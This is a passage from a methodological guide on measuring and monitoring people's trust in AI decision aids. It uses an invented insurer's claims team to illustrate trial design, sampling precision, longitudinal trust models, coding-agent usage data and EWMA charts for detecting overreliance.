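The insurer then needs to know how accurate the handlers and the system each are when working alone on the same claims. In the trial described earlier, the handlers scored 75% and the system 80%. If the handlers had been tested on ordinary office files and the system on the vendor's own test set, the handlers might have scored lower only because their files were harder.

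Test claims are often easier than real ones because tidy files are the simplest to mark. Suppose the system is right on 90% of claims with complete documents and 65% of claims with gaps. If gaps affect 40% of real claims but only 10% of test claims, the system will score 87.5% in the test and 80% at work. The insurer can avoid this by drawing recent claims at random within each type and not filling in missing documents. It should exclude claims that the vendor used to build the system, because the system may already have learned their outcomes, and it should not give handlers files they have dealt with before.

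The people in the trial also need to resemble those who will use the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on testing for the US Air Force, describes operational testing as measuring what a system can accomplish with representative personnel in the planned environment. Volunteers for an AI trial may be unusually keen on AI. If 25 of the 40 handlers volunteer and average 4.8 on a trust scale, while the other 15 would have averaged 3.2, the average for the whole team is 4.2. The insurer can prevent this bias by having all the handlers take part during paid hours. If it can't, it should at least compare the volunteers with the rest on experience, type of work and past accuracy.

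Participants who drop out cause a similar problem, even in a randomised experiment. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, lost 120 of 419 online participants. Of those who left, 63% were in groups that had read an explanation of how the system worked, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more patient or more interested than the others.

### A trial with right and wrong advice

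The next step is an answer-first trial like the one described earlier, with advice that the insurer knows to be right or wrong. The wrong advice should come from the system's own errors. Errors that a manager makes up, such as a refusal that cites the wrong customer's policy, may be too obvious, which would make handlers look better at resisting bad advice than they are.

If the system rarely errs, the insurer may need to include more errors in the trial than handlers would meet at work. RAIR and RSR use separate sets of cases, so the error rate doesn't enter their formulas directly. But handlers who notice frequent errors may become suspicious of all advice, so the insurer should stay as close to the real error rate as its sample allows, and tell handlers how they did only after the trial. It should also hold back some claims with known answers, which it can later place among ordinary work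 as seeded cases.

### How precise the trial is

The invented team's RSR, the share of right first answers that handlers kept against wrong advice, was .60. It came from 300 judgements by 40 people, and one person's judgements tend to be similar. Priya may keep her right answer nearly every time while Tom switches to the wrong advice, so a seventh or eighth judgement from Tom adds less information than a first judgement from someone new.

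The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this similarity, here among judgements by the same handler. With m judgements per person, the calculation is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective number = judgements / design effect

95% margin = 1.96 × √[RSR × (1 − RSR) / effective number]

Each handler contributed 7.5 of the 300 judgements on average. If the ICC is .1, the design effect is 1 + 6.5 × .1, or 1.65, and the 300 judgements give about as much information as 182 independent ones. The margin is then 7.1 percentage points, so the team's true RSR plausibly lies between .53 and .67. Treating all 300 judgements as independent would give a margin of 5.5 points, which is too narrow.

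| Design, with an RSR of .60 and an ICC of .1 | Judgements | Effective number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 handlers, 7.5 judgements each | 300 | 182 | 7.1 points |
| 40 handlers, 15 judgements each | 600 | 250 | 6.1 points |
| 80 handlers, 7.5 judgements each | 600 | 364 | 5.0 points |

Recruiting more people therefore improves precision more than giving the same people more claims. The effective number could not exceed 400 (40 / .1), and the margin could not fall below 4.8 points, however many claims the 40 handlers judged. The ICC of .1 is an assumption until the insurer can estimate it from the trial. If it were .3, the margin would be 9.5 points.

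If the insurer repeats the trial a year later with the same number of judgements, the difference between the two rounds has a margin of about 10 points, or somewhat less if individual handlers keep their habits. A fall in RSR from .60 to .53 could therefore be due to chance. This uncertainty also affects any control limits the insurer later sets to separate ordinary variation from real change.

Results for a single type of claim are even less precise. In the earlier breakdown, handlers were right and the system wrong in 60 windscreen judgements and 240 injury judgements. If the RSR were .60 for each type, the margins would be about 13 points for windscreen claims and 8 points for injury claims.

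Some decisions stay the same despite this uncertainty. In the trial, handlers caught 180 of the AI's errors and rejected 120 pieces of good advice, so the team beat the AI alone. RAIR was .70, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If both true rates were at the bottom of their ranges, handlers would catch about 159 errors and reject about 145 pieces of good advice, and the team would still narrowly beat the AI alone.

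The calculation accounts for variation between people but not between claims. If all 40 handlers judged the same 50 claims, the system's 400 wrong recommendations would be only ten different errors, each seen 40 times. An RSR based on ten errors is weak evidence of how handlers would respond to a different error. The insurer could instead draw 500 claims and give each to four handlers, which requires the same 2,000 judgements but includes about 100 different errors.

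### A university that measured trust before and after launch

*Adopting Information Systems at Work* (Müller, Nohe and colleagues, 2023) followed employees of a large public university in Germany as it replaced paper invoices with an electronic system. The paper does not present the system as AI, and the system processed invoices rather than recommending decisions. The study is still a useful guide because it surveyed real staff before the launch of a system they had to use.

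The university launched the system on 18 August 2020. Müller and colleagues surveyed staff about a month before launch, shortly after first use, and five and ten months after launch. Average processing time fell from 10.5 days to 2.3, so staff had good reason to think more highly of the system as they used it.

Of the 1,176 employees who had to use the system, 313 (26.6%) answered at least one of the four surveys. They could join or leave at any point, and 46.6% of the values in the data were missing. If most of the gaps came from people skipping whole surveys, each survey had roughly 170 respondents on average, or one in seven of those eligible. Respondents with and without missing data did not differ significantly in age, sex, length of service or disposition to trust technology. That is reassuring, but some people may still have stopped answering because they had lost trust since their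 last survey, and the comparison did not include the 863 employees who never took part.

Three items measured trust on a scale of 1 to 7. The estimated average was 3.85 before launch and rose by 0.34, to about 4.19, after first use. Müller and colleagues describe 0.34 as the rise at every time point, but they had chosen a curve because it fitted better than a straight line, so in their model the figure applies only to the first interval. Trust rose quickly at first, stayed fairly stable until the fifth month, and then rose again.

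Employees' initial trust varied, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, but it did not predict how much their trust grew. The estimated variation in how fast trust grew was large but not statistically significant. Taken at face value, it would mean that trust fell after first use for about a quarter of employees, even though the average rose.

The factors that went with trust also changed. These are standardised coefficients, which show the strength of each link after allowing for the other factors in the same analysis:

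| Factor | Before launch | After first use | Five months | Ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust technology | .22 | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |
| Usability | not asked | .64 | .38 | .39 |
| Reliability | not asked | .22 | .30 | no clear link |
| Credibility of its information | not asked | no clear link | .18 | .25 |
| Abilities of the people responsible | not asked | no clear link | no clear link | .19 |

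Staff could judge usability within minutes but needed longer to find out whether the system's information was credible. The system's appearance had no clear link with trust at any point. Support and participation also had no clear link with trust when analysed alongside the system's qualities. *Building trust in workplace information systems* (2025), a later study in four companies, likewise found that only system properties were associated with higher trust.

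The drop in the importance of disposition is less certain than the table suggests. Disposition was the only factor in the analysis before launch, but one of eight afterwards. If people who trust easily also rate a new system as more usable, some of the effect of disposition would be attributed to usability. Staff also rated usability and trust in the same survey, so a general liking for the system could have raised both ratings.

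Employees who trusted the system more reported a bigger fall in how often they copied or printed invoices. The link was modest after first use (coefficient .27) and at five months (.20), and there was no clear link at ten months. Müller and colleagues suggest that working without paper may have become a habit by then.

### Reading a pre-launch score, and measuring again after first use

An average of 3.85, close to the middle of the scale, could mean that staff were lukewarm about the invoice system or that they had no idea how good it would be. Two of the three trust items concerned relying on the system, which nobody could do yet. At the same level of underlying trust, people answered these two items differently before launch than they did later. Müller and colleagues allowed for this when they tested whether the questionnaire was comparable over time, but their growth analysis appears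 to use the average of all three items. Part of the early rise may therefore reflect a change in how people answered rather than in how much they trusted the system.

The invented insurer should therefore call its pre-launch score a measure of expectations. The score can help explain why some handlers start out more cautious than others, but it is a poor baseline for judging later drift. The first trust score taken after handlers have used the system is a better one, and it also shows whether use corrected their expectations. Handlers who expected 92 correct recommendations in 100 and now expect 82 are better calibrated, even though their trust score has fallen.

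Porter and Fealing's experiment gives an idea of how much practice people need before their use of an automated system settles. Participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings and could let an automated helper decide for them. The helper was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. Participants filled in a nine-item trust scale before training, after a round of single decisions, and after a round in which they had to accept or refuse the helper's decisions in blocks of four. Their use of the helper settled after 15 decisions on average, although for 12% of participants it never settled.

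Those decisions took seconds, and points appeared immediately, but a claims handler may wait weeks to learn that a refusal was wrong. The insurer should time the second survey by how many recommendations a handler has seen and later been able to check, rather than by the calendar. Thirty checked claims per handler might be a reasonable target for windscreen claims but impractical for injury claims.

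After the single decisions, trust had fallen among people with the 60% helper and had not changed significantly among those with the 90% helper. After the blocks of four, it fell in both groups, although neither helper had become less accurate. In the blocks, participants could no longer overrule individual decisions and faced a new penalty for errors. These changes might explain the fall, but so might boredom, because no group continued with single decisions. Even so, an insurer whose handlers will approve recommendations in batches shouldn't take its baseline from a trial in which they consider each one separately.

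### A comparison group or a staggered start

The university ran extra training between the fifth and tenth months, when trust began to rise again. Müller and colleagues think the training probably helped, but they can't confirm it because they had no comparison group without the training.

The insurer can avoid this problem by staggering the launch. It could draw lots so that 20 handlers start in January and 20 in April, and give both groups the same surveys on the same dates. Suppose trust in the system rises from 3.9 to 4.6 among the January starters and from 3.9 to 4.3 among those still waiting. The insurer can credit only 0.3 points of the 0.7-point rise to using the system. The rest might come from a popular new manager, favourable news about AI, or answering the same questions a second time.

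The waiting group also provides a check on accuracy. If its unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 70% over the winter, claims have probably become harder, and that, rather than the system, would explain a similar fall among the January starters.

Handlers who sit together will talk about the system, so those still waiting for it may form an opinion of it from colleagues. Drawing lots by whole office or work group, rather than by individual, reduces this but leaves few units to compare. With eight groups of five, one unusual supervisor could distort the result. The comparison also ends in April, when everyone has the system, so the insurer has to decide beforehand how long a delay it needs.

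### What official test guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense (DoD) includes trust in its guidance on testing AI. According to CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre, the department's instructions and manuals cover what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how. Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

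DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building up evidence of trustworthiness through repeated tests, but describes its measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Civilian organisations can also test trust early, but they shouldn't expect to find a settled method. Testers who need the concepts first can use the working definitions in Razin and Alexander's *Developing AI Trust* (2024), which separate trustworthiness from the way people come to trust.

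The nine-item scale that Porter and Fealing used is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire that researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed. Four items cover understanding of the system and five cover its performance, each on a scale of 1 to 7. Wojton, Porter and colleagues found these two factors in both a military-affiliated and a civilian sample in 2020.

The two scores should stay separate. A handler who fully understands that the system is poor at injury claims might give 7 on every understanding item and 2 on every performance item. The overall average would be 4.2, which looks like moderate trust in a system the handler considers bad. The understanding items can still be useful before training, because they show who thinks they know the system's limits without having seen any.

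Porter and Fealing also tested whether TOAST scores matched behaviour and found no correlation (r = −.03). They measured how sharply each person turned to manual sorting as the penalty for errors rose, not how often they used the helper overall. The result is therefore evidence against using TOAST to predict how people respond to risk, and weaker evidence about reliance in general.

DoD set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy. Its guidebook, which Mellinger, Brooks and two colleagues published in April 2025, recommends how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). The guidebook covers both the trustworthiness of these systems and their operators' trust in them.

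An Army laboratory working for the center has tried such measurement in the field. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing. In one exercise, soldiers answered trust questionnaires before training on an armed drone, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. This schedule separates the effects of training and use, which a single before-and-after comparison would combine.

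The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because it considered general trust scales too far removed from battle. Soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. A factor analysis produced four factors, one of which made little sense, and Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly. They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis covered only 67 soldiers across three events, so the factors might have been unstable even with better questions.

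## How trust changes as people use a system

Trust scores keep changing after a system goes into use, and most changes need no response. The invented claims team's average might fall in the week when handlers learn that the AI system wrongly refused a storm claim, then recover over the next month. This is probably a normal reaction to an error. Drift is a lasting change, so the insurer can recognise it only if it knows how scores normally rise and fall.

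### Regularities from the laboratory

Most experiments have measured trust once, at the end. Researchers who ask for a rating after every task have found three regularities, which Guo and Yang (2020) built into a mathematical model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*.

People adjust their trust in a system from its previous level. Someone who rates a system at 80 out of 100 before a task will usually rate it close to 80 afterwards, even if the system was wrong.

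Failures also affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Failures that rare can surprise people, so Yang and her colleagues tested a system that failed often. It advised 75 people on which pictures they had seen before, and its advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A failure still lowered trust more than a success raised it.

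Trust settles as people gain experience with the same system. It settled more slowly among the university staff whom Müller and colleagues followed.

### A model with two running totals

The model described earlier of how teammates' opinions spread extends Guo and Yang's model. Both keep two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. These totals determine the shape of a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose average is the person's expected trust.

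expected trust = α / (α + β)

after a success, α grows by w<sub>s</sub>

after a failure, β grows by w<sub>f</sub>

The starting values represent a person's trust before they first use the system, and the weights w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> represent how strongly they react to each success and failure. Suppose Tom, the new handler in the invented team, starts with an α of 6 and a β of 4, with weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

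| What Tom sees | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | .60 |
| Ten right recommendations | 16 | 4 | .80 |
| One wrong recommendation | 16 | 7 | .70 |
| Five more right ones | 21 | 7 | .75 |

One error removes half the trust gained from ten successes. Tom's trust would return to .80 only after 12 correct recommendations in a row, so a survey two weeks after the error could still show it below its peak, even though nothing else had gone wrong.

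The same error affects an experienced user less. If Priya has also reached .80, but with an α of 160 and a β of 40, one wrong recommendation takes her only to .79. This is how the model makes trust settle. For a system that is right in a constant share r of cases, trust approaches:

r × w<sub>s</sub> / [r × w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) × w<sub>f</sub>]

With Tom's weights and a system that is right 80% of the time, trust settles at .57. It would settle at .80 for a person who gave successes and failures equal weight. The starting values drop out of the formula, so in the model, long-run differences in trust depend on how people react to evidence, not on how much they trusted the system at the start.

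In the first weeks, trust scores depend heavily on luck. Suppose several handlers share Tom's starting values and weights, and the system is right 80% of the time for all of them. After ten recommendations, a handler who saw seven correct ones would score .50, and one who saw nine would score .68. After 100 recommendations, handlers with similar luck (76 or 84 correct) would score .52 and .63. An insurer should therefore expect individual scores to spread out soon after launch and move closer together later, even if everyone uses the same system in the same way.

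Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones while a detector warned them of threats. They predicted each person's trust ratings using data from the other 38 and the ratings that person had already given. The typical error was .072, smaller than the errors of two older models.

### Where the model breaks down

Every failure adds the same amount, w<sub>f</sub>, to β. But in a claims office, one error may be a request for a document already in the file, and another may leave a family without money for a new roof. No single value of w<sub>f</sub> can describe a handler's reaction to both.

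Even in the low-stakes picture task, the effect of an error on trust depended on its consequences. Participants chose a picture, saw the advice, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. Trust fell more after wrong advice when the final answer was also wrong, meaning the person had followed the advice. It also fell slightly more when the person's first choice had been right, though the evidence for this was weaker. Trust rose more after right advice when the person's first choice had been wrong. Yang and colleagues explain these differences by known biases in judgement, such as rating a decision by how it turned out. Two handlers who see the same ten errors can therefore end up with different trust scores because one overruled the system and the other did not.

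The model also requires people to see whether the system was right, but a handler may never learn that a payment was too high. β then includes only the errors that someone noticed, and trust can rise for months because the rest stay hidden.

A third weakness is that old experience counts as much as new experience, so after a long good record, trust falls slowly when the system gets worse. Suppose Tom's trust has reached .80 with totals of 16 and 4, and Priya's has reached .80 with 160 and 40. An update then leaves the claims system right only half the time. After 40 more recommendations, Tom's trust would be .36 and Priya's .64, if she had the same weights. Guo and Yang assumed constant reliability, so their test can't show whether experienced people really react this slowly. If they do, an insurer that waits for its most experienced handlers to lose trust will learn of a bad update late.

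### Three types of people

Some people don't follow the average pattern. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to keep a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for intruders. An automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time helped them. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials.

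An algorithm then grouped people by their average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and by how far their ratings were from the Beta model's predictions.

| Type | People | Trust ratings | Typical error of the model | Followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | Fairly high, changing much as the model predicts | .057 | 42% of trials |
| Disbelievers | 25 | Low throughout | .064 | 18% of trials |
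| Oscillators | 14 | Large swings | .243 | 40% of trials |

The first name refers to Bayesian updating, which means adjusting a belief in proportion to new evidence. For this group, the average fitted weights were 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, which seems to contradict the rule that failures weigh more. But how far trust moves also depends on its current level. The group's average starting values put trust at .64, where it has further to fall than to rise, so a failure would still have moved it about one and a half times as far as a success. Failures may therefore appear to weigh more partly because of the scale itself.

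The oscillators are mainly the people whom the model failed to describe. Their fitted weights were close to zero, so the model predicted a constant trust of about .5 with wide scatter. The fit doesn't show whether they were reacting to something the model leaves out, moving the slider carelessly or changing their minds. They followed the detector without checking about as often as the Bayesian group did, so the swings in their ratings had no visible effect on how much they relied on it overall.

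"Disbeliever" is an unfair name for someone who doubts a detector that is wrong in a third of cases, because that is below the 70% reliability at which Chung and Yang say such an aid becomes useful. The disbelievers checked the photographs in 78% of trials, and their detection scores were no worse than anyone else's. They lost points on the steering task, probably because they spent more time away from it. A low, steady trust score can therefore belong to someone who is well calibrated.

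The three types have appeared in three experiments. Guo and Yang first named them in their sample of 39. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found them again in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), among 45 people who searched 100 houses in a simulated town while a drone advised them when to send in an armoured robot first. The three studies are not fully independent, because Yang worked on all of them and they sorted people by the same kind of measures. Chung and Yang mention two other teams that grouped people by different data and each found two types.

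None of these experiments sorted the same people into types twice. A type describes how someone rated one system in one session, which for Chung and Yang meant about half an hour of trials. These experiments provide no evidence that a disbeliever will still be one three months later, or will distrust a different system.

Employers also can't reliably identify the types in advance. Chung and Yang compared 28 personal characteristics and found differences on seven, when chance alone would produce one or two. The most believable difference is that disbelievers expected less of automation from the start, which Bhat and colleagues had also found. A decision tree built on the seven characteristics classified 70.0% of people correctly, the same share as guessing that everyone belongs to the largest group. The paper describes a test on a fifth of the sample, or 26 people, but no whole number out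 of 26 gives 70.0%. The published results do match 91 out of all 130, so they may include the people whose data built the tree.

A team of 40 with the same proportions would have about 28 Bayesian decision makers, eight disbelievers and four oscillators. If the trust scores of all four oscillators, a tenth of the team, fell by three points on a seven-point scale in the same week, the team's average would fall by 0.3. That is almost as large as the rise that Müller and colleagues measured after first use.

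### Changes over weeks and months

Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. Longer studies have fewer measurements, but they show changes that a laboratory session can't, including changes in what people base their trust on.

Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed employees from various US industries in three waves. They distinguished calculative trust, based on weighing gains against costs, from cognitive trust, based on judged competence, and affective trust, based on emotion. They used a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether one measure predicts a later value of another after accounting for the second measure's earlier value. Calculative trust predicted later cognitive trust, and cognitive trust predicted later affective trust. Both relationships also held in reverse.

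When a team surveys its staff every year, the average can therefore stay the same while people's reasons for trusting the system change. A handler who gave the system 5 out of 7 last year because it saved time might give it 5 this year out of attachment to a familiar tool. In the panel, only calculative trust predicted critical thinking about AI, so this change could affect how closely people check the system's output. However, surveys can't rule out an outside cause, such as a better version of the AI, and simple models of this kind can make lasting differences between people look like changes within them.

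Other researchers have tracked decisions instead of attitudes. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies of corporate credit rating, each with three sessions. Participants estimated a company's rating, saw the estimate of an AI system that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their own. Over time, their first estimates became more like the AI's. When their estimate was far from the AI's, participants were more likely to revise it, but they moved it a smaller fraction of the distance.

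*When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, by Lee, Woo and colleagues, describes two experiments with 122 and 135 business students in South Korea. The students rated 30 companies on a 20-point scale, ten per session, over about two months. They agreed to revise their estimate in about a third of cases. In the first experiment, the gap between a student's own estimate and the AI's shrank by about 0.04 points with each company rated. In the second, where students also saw the company's rating from the previous year, the gap grew by 0.08 points with each company.

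Those two figures hold the session constant. The analysis also has separate terms for the later sessions. If these use the first session as their reference, as is usual, the average gap narrowed in both experiments between the first and third sessions, by about 1 point without the previous rating and about 2 points with it. Students found out how well they had done only at the end of each session, so they may have learned more from feedback than from practice.

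*The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the same researchers from the Journal of Management Studies, adds that full-time employees behaved broadly similarly and that most participants never deferred completely to the AI. It presents the results as people learning to trust the AI. However, the earlier experiments did not measure trust, and people can learn to imitate a good adviser's estimates without changing their attitude towards the adviser.

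This convergence makes the measures of reliance described earlier harder to interpret. In the invented trial, handlers and the system disagreed at first on 700 of 2,000 judgements, and handlers switched to its advice in 57% of those. If a year of use reduced the disagreements to 500 and handlers still switched 57% of the time, the agreement rate would rise from 85% to 89%. Handlers would be no more willing to switch than before, but a manager might read the rise as growing reliance. The effect on handlers' own accuracy would depend on which disagreements had disappeared. They would be more accurate alone if they had learned from the system's good recommendations, but if they had adopted its mistakes, they would have stopped catching them.

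The AI in the credit studies was accurate enough to justify its growing influence. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* tested advice of differing accuracy outside the laboratory, with 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. They tended to use the algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. People can therefore learn to rely on an algorithm less as well as more, at least when they find out how their predictions turned out.

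Use can also grow while people become less sure that they can check the results. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German campus three times, two to three months apart. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while respondents' confidence that they could prove an answer correct fell for harder problems. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of answers were right, but respondents' belief in their answers was 34.6 percentage points higher.

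The three waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and the researchers ran no significance tests. People also joined and left between waves. The number of daily users rose from 11 to 22, but some of the 22 may already have been daily users who had not answered the first survey. The study is too small to show how answers usually change, but it is a reason to ask staff separately whether they use a system and whether they could tell if it was wrong.

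### Experienced users of a coding agent

Much larger numbers come from a company's own records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

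Anthropic suggests that auto-approval rose gradually because users steadily came to trust the agent more. The agent was also becoming more trustworthy. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But nobody asked the users whether they trusted the agent, and several other explanations fit the figures.

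One possible explanation for the rise in auto-approval with experience is that people adjusted the settings to their taste. Every new user starts with manual approval, and someone who would have chosen auto-approval on the first day may take weeks to find or change the setting. Anthropic acknowledges this. If this were the whole explanation, auto-approval would rise with experience without any change in trust.

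Another explanation is that less trusting users left. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody changed their behaviour. The people with 750 sessions were certainly unusual. Anthropic's figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the analysis appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

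Anthropic's preferred explanation for both trends is that people change how they supervise the agent. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. This is plausible. If each style had its own fixed rate of interruption, and sessions had similar numbers of turns, the shift from 20% to 40% auto-approval would explain the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupted about 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% under manual approval. If the real difference is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more for some other reason, such as harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

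People interrupt agents for many reasons, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Judging whether supervision had improved would require knowing what share of failing runs people stopped, which the records don't show.

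Skill is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and uses a model to rate how well each user understood the task. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts may delegate more because they can describe a job precisely enough for the agent to continue alone. However, much of the gap reflects other differences between sessions. The raw difference is 140%, but it falls to about 41% after adjusting for factors such as the type and value of the work, with 9% more actions at each of the four steps from novice to expert.

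The records best support the claim that experienced users supervise differently from new ones. They are weaker evidence that individuals come to trust the agent more, because the published comparison is between people at different levels of experience. An insurer introducing an agent could avoid this problem by following the same handlers from their first session and keeping the early records of those who stop using it. If the handlers who stayed had auto-approved 40% of their sessions in the first month, the later figure would not be evidence of growing trust. If they had started at 20%, the insurer could ask them why they changed and compare their answers with their trust scores from the same months.

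## Monitoring for drift and finding its cause

Monitoring means repeating some of the baseline measurements while a system is in use, to notice drift and find its cause. Suppose the insurer in the invented example repeats its answer-first trial a year after launch. It uses the same 2,000 cases, assigned so that no handler sees the same case twice. The AI system is still right on 80% of them, and the handlers' first answers are as good as before.

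| | Baseline | One year on |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 280 of 400, or .70 | 360 of 400, or .90 |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 180 of 300, or .60 | 60 of 300, or .20 |
| Final decisions that match the AI's advice | 85% | 95% |
| Final decisions that are right | 83% | 81% |
| Average trust after using the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

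The handlers now accept 80 more pieces of good advice, but they also give up 120 more right answers, so the team makes 40 more mistakes. A manager who saw only the trust score and the agreement rate would miss this and think the launch had gone well.

This loss arose partly because handlers became worse at telling right advice from wrong, not only because they follow the AI more often. At baseline, they switched to right advice 30 percentage points more often than to wrong advice, but a year later the gap is only 10 points. If they had kept the 30-point gap while following the AI in as many disagreements as they do now, about 84% of their decisions would have been right, so they need help to recognise bad advice.

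Anyone monitoring accuracy alone might have missed the change, because with 2,000 judgements in each round, a two-point difference is within the range of chance. The fall in RSR from .60 to .20 is far too large to be due to chance.

### A monitoring routine

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after some wrong outputs, and relaxes again when the assistant proves reliable. The example is only an illustration, but it shows why a team needs repeated measurements, since a single survey could capture only one of these stages.

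The claims team could use this schedule:

| Measurement | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Three-item trust scale (S-TIAS) | Every Friday | Handlers and managers, as a team average |
| Agreement rate, time per file, successful appeals | Weekly, from existing records | Managers, by type of claim |
| Seeded cases with right and wrong advice | About 20 a week across the team | Each handler privately; managers as a team rate |
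| Full trust scale, with separate trust and distrust scores | Quarterly | Handlers and managers, as team averages |
| Answer-first trial | Yearly and after a major update | Handlers and managers, with the counts |

Each measurement covers a gap in the others. Records are easy to collect, but they can't show whether a handler who agreed with the system had checked the file. Seeded cases can, because the insurer knows the answer. If ten of the 20 seeded cases carry wrong advice, the insurer has 130 such cases after a quarter. That is enough to estimate the share that handlers catch to within about 9 percentage points, though the margin is somewhat wider once the similarity between decisions by the same handler is taken into account. This share is not the same as RSR, which requires handlers to give a first answer before they see the advice, because the live system shows its advice immediately.

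The other ten seeded cases contain correct advice. Without them, handlers could score perfectly by rejecting the advice in any case that looked like a test. The insurer also has to intercept every seeded case before the system sends a payment or a letter.

Someone must be responsible for responding when a result crosses a limit. In the claims team, a named analyst first checks for a data error or a drop in the number of people answering, then tests for the causes described below. If handlers catch fewer than 80% of planted wrong refusals, the limit the insurer set before launch, a second handler starts checking refusals that day, even if the cause is still unknown. The insurer should not reset the baseline until it has found the cause and decided that the new level is acceptable, because resetting it sooner would make a problem look normal on its charts.

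### The EWMA chart

Weekly averages go up and down for no important reason. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart smooths them, which makes a small lasting change easier to see. Each new point on the chart is:

z = λx + (1 − λ)z′

Here x is this week's average, z′ is the previous point, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new value. With a λ of .2, this week's average counts for 20% of the point, last week's for 16% and the one before for 12.8%.

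The chart raises an alarm when z crosses a limit:

limits = baseline ± k × s × √[λ / (2 − λ)]

where s is the standard deviation of the weekly averages in a stable period, and k sets how many standard errors z may move. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives 3 as the default for k. The insurer chooses 2.7. With a baseline of 4.8 and a weekly standard deviation of 0.20, the limits are 4.8 ± 0.18, or 4.62 and 4.98.

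Suppose the team's average moves to 5.1 and stays there.

| Week | Team average, x | Point on the chart, z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.860 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.908 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.946 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 4.977 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.002 |

The alarm comes in week five. If the average had returned to 4.8 after one week, z would have peaked at 4.86 and no alarm would have prompted an investigation. With z starting at the baseline, a single week could trigger the alarm only if its average was above 5.7 or below 3.9. The upper limit matters as much as the lower one, because a rise in trust may be overtrust.

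### What false and slow alarms cost

Narrow limits catch a change sooner but raise more false alarms. SAS gives the average waiting time for each combination of k and λ. The figures below are for a λ of .25, the value in its table closest to the insurer's .2, and the shifts assume the insurer's weekly standard deviation.

| k | Average time to a false alarm | To detect a shift of 0.3 | To detect a shift of 0.1 |
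|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 2.5 | 124 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 3 | 503 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 48 weeks |

Smoothing makes detection much faster. A chart of unsmoothed weekly averages (λ = 1) with k = 3 would take 15 weeks on average to detect the shift of 0.3.

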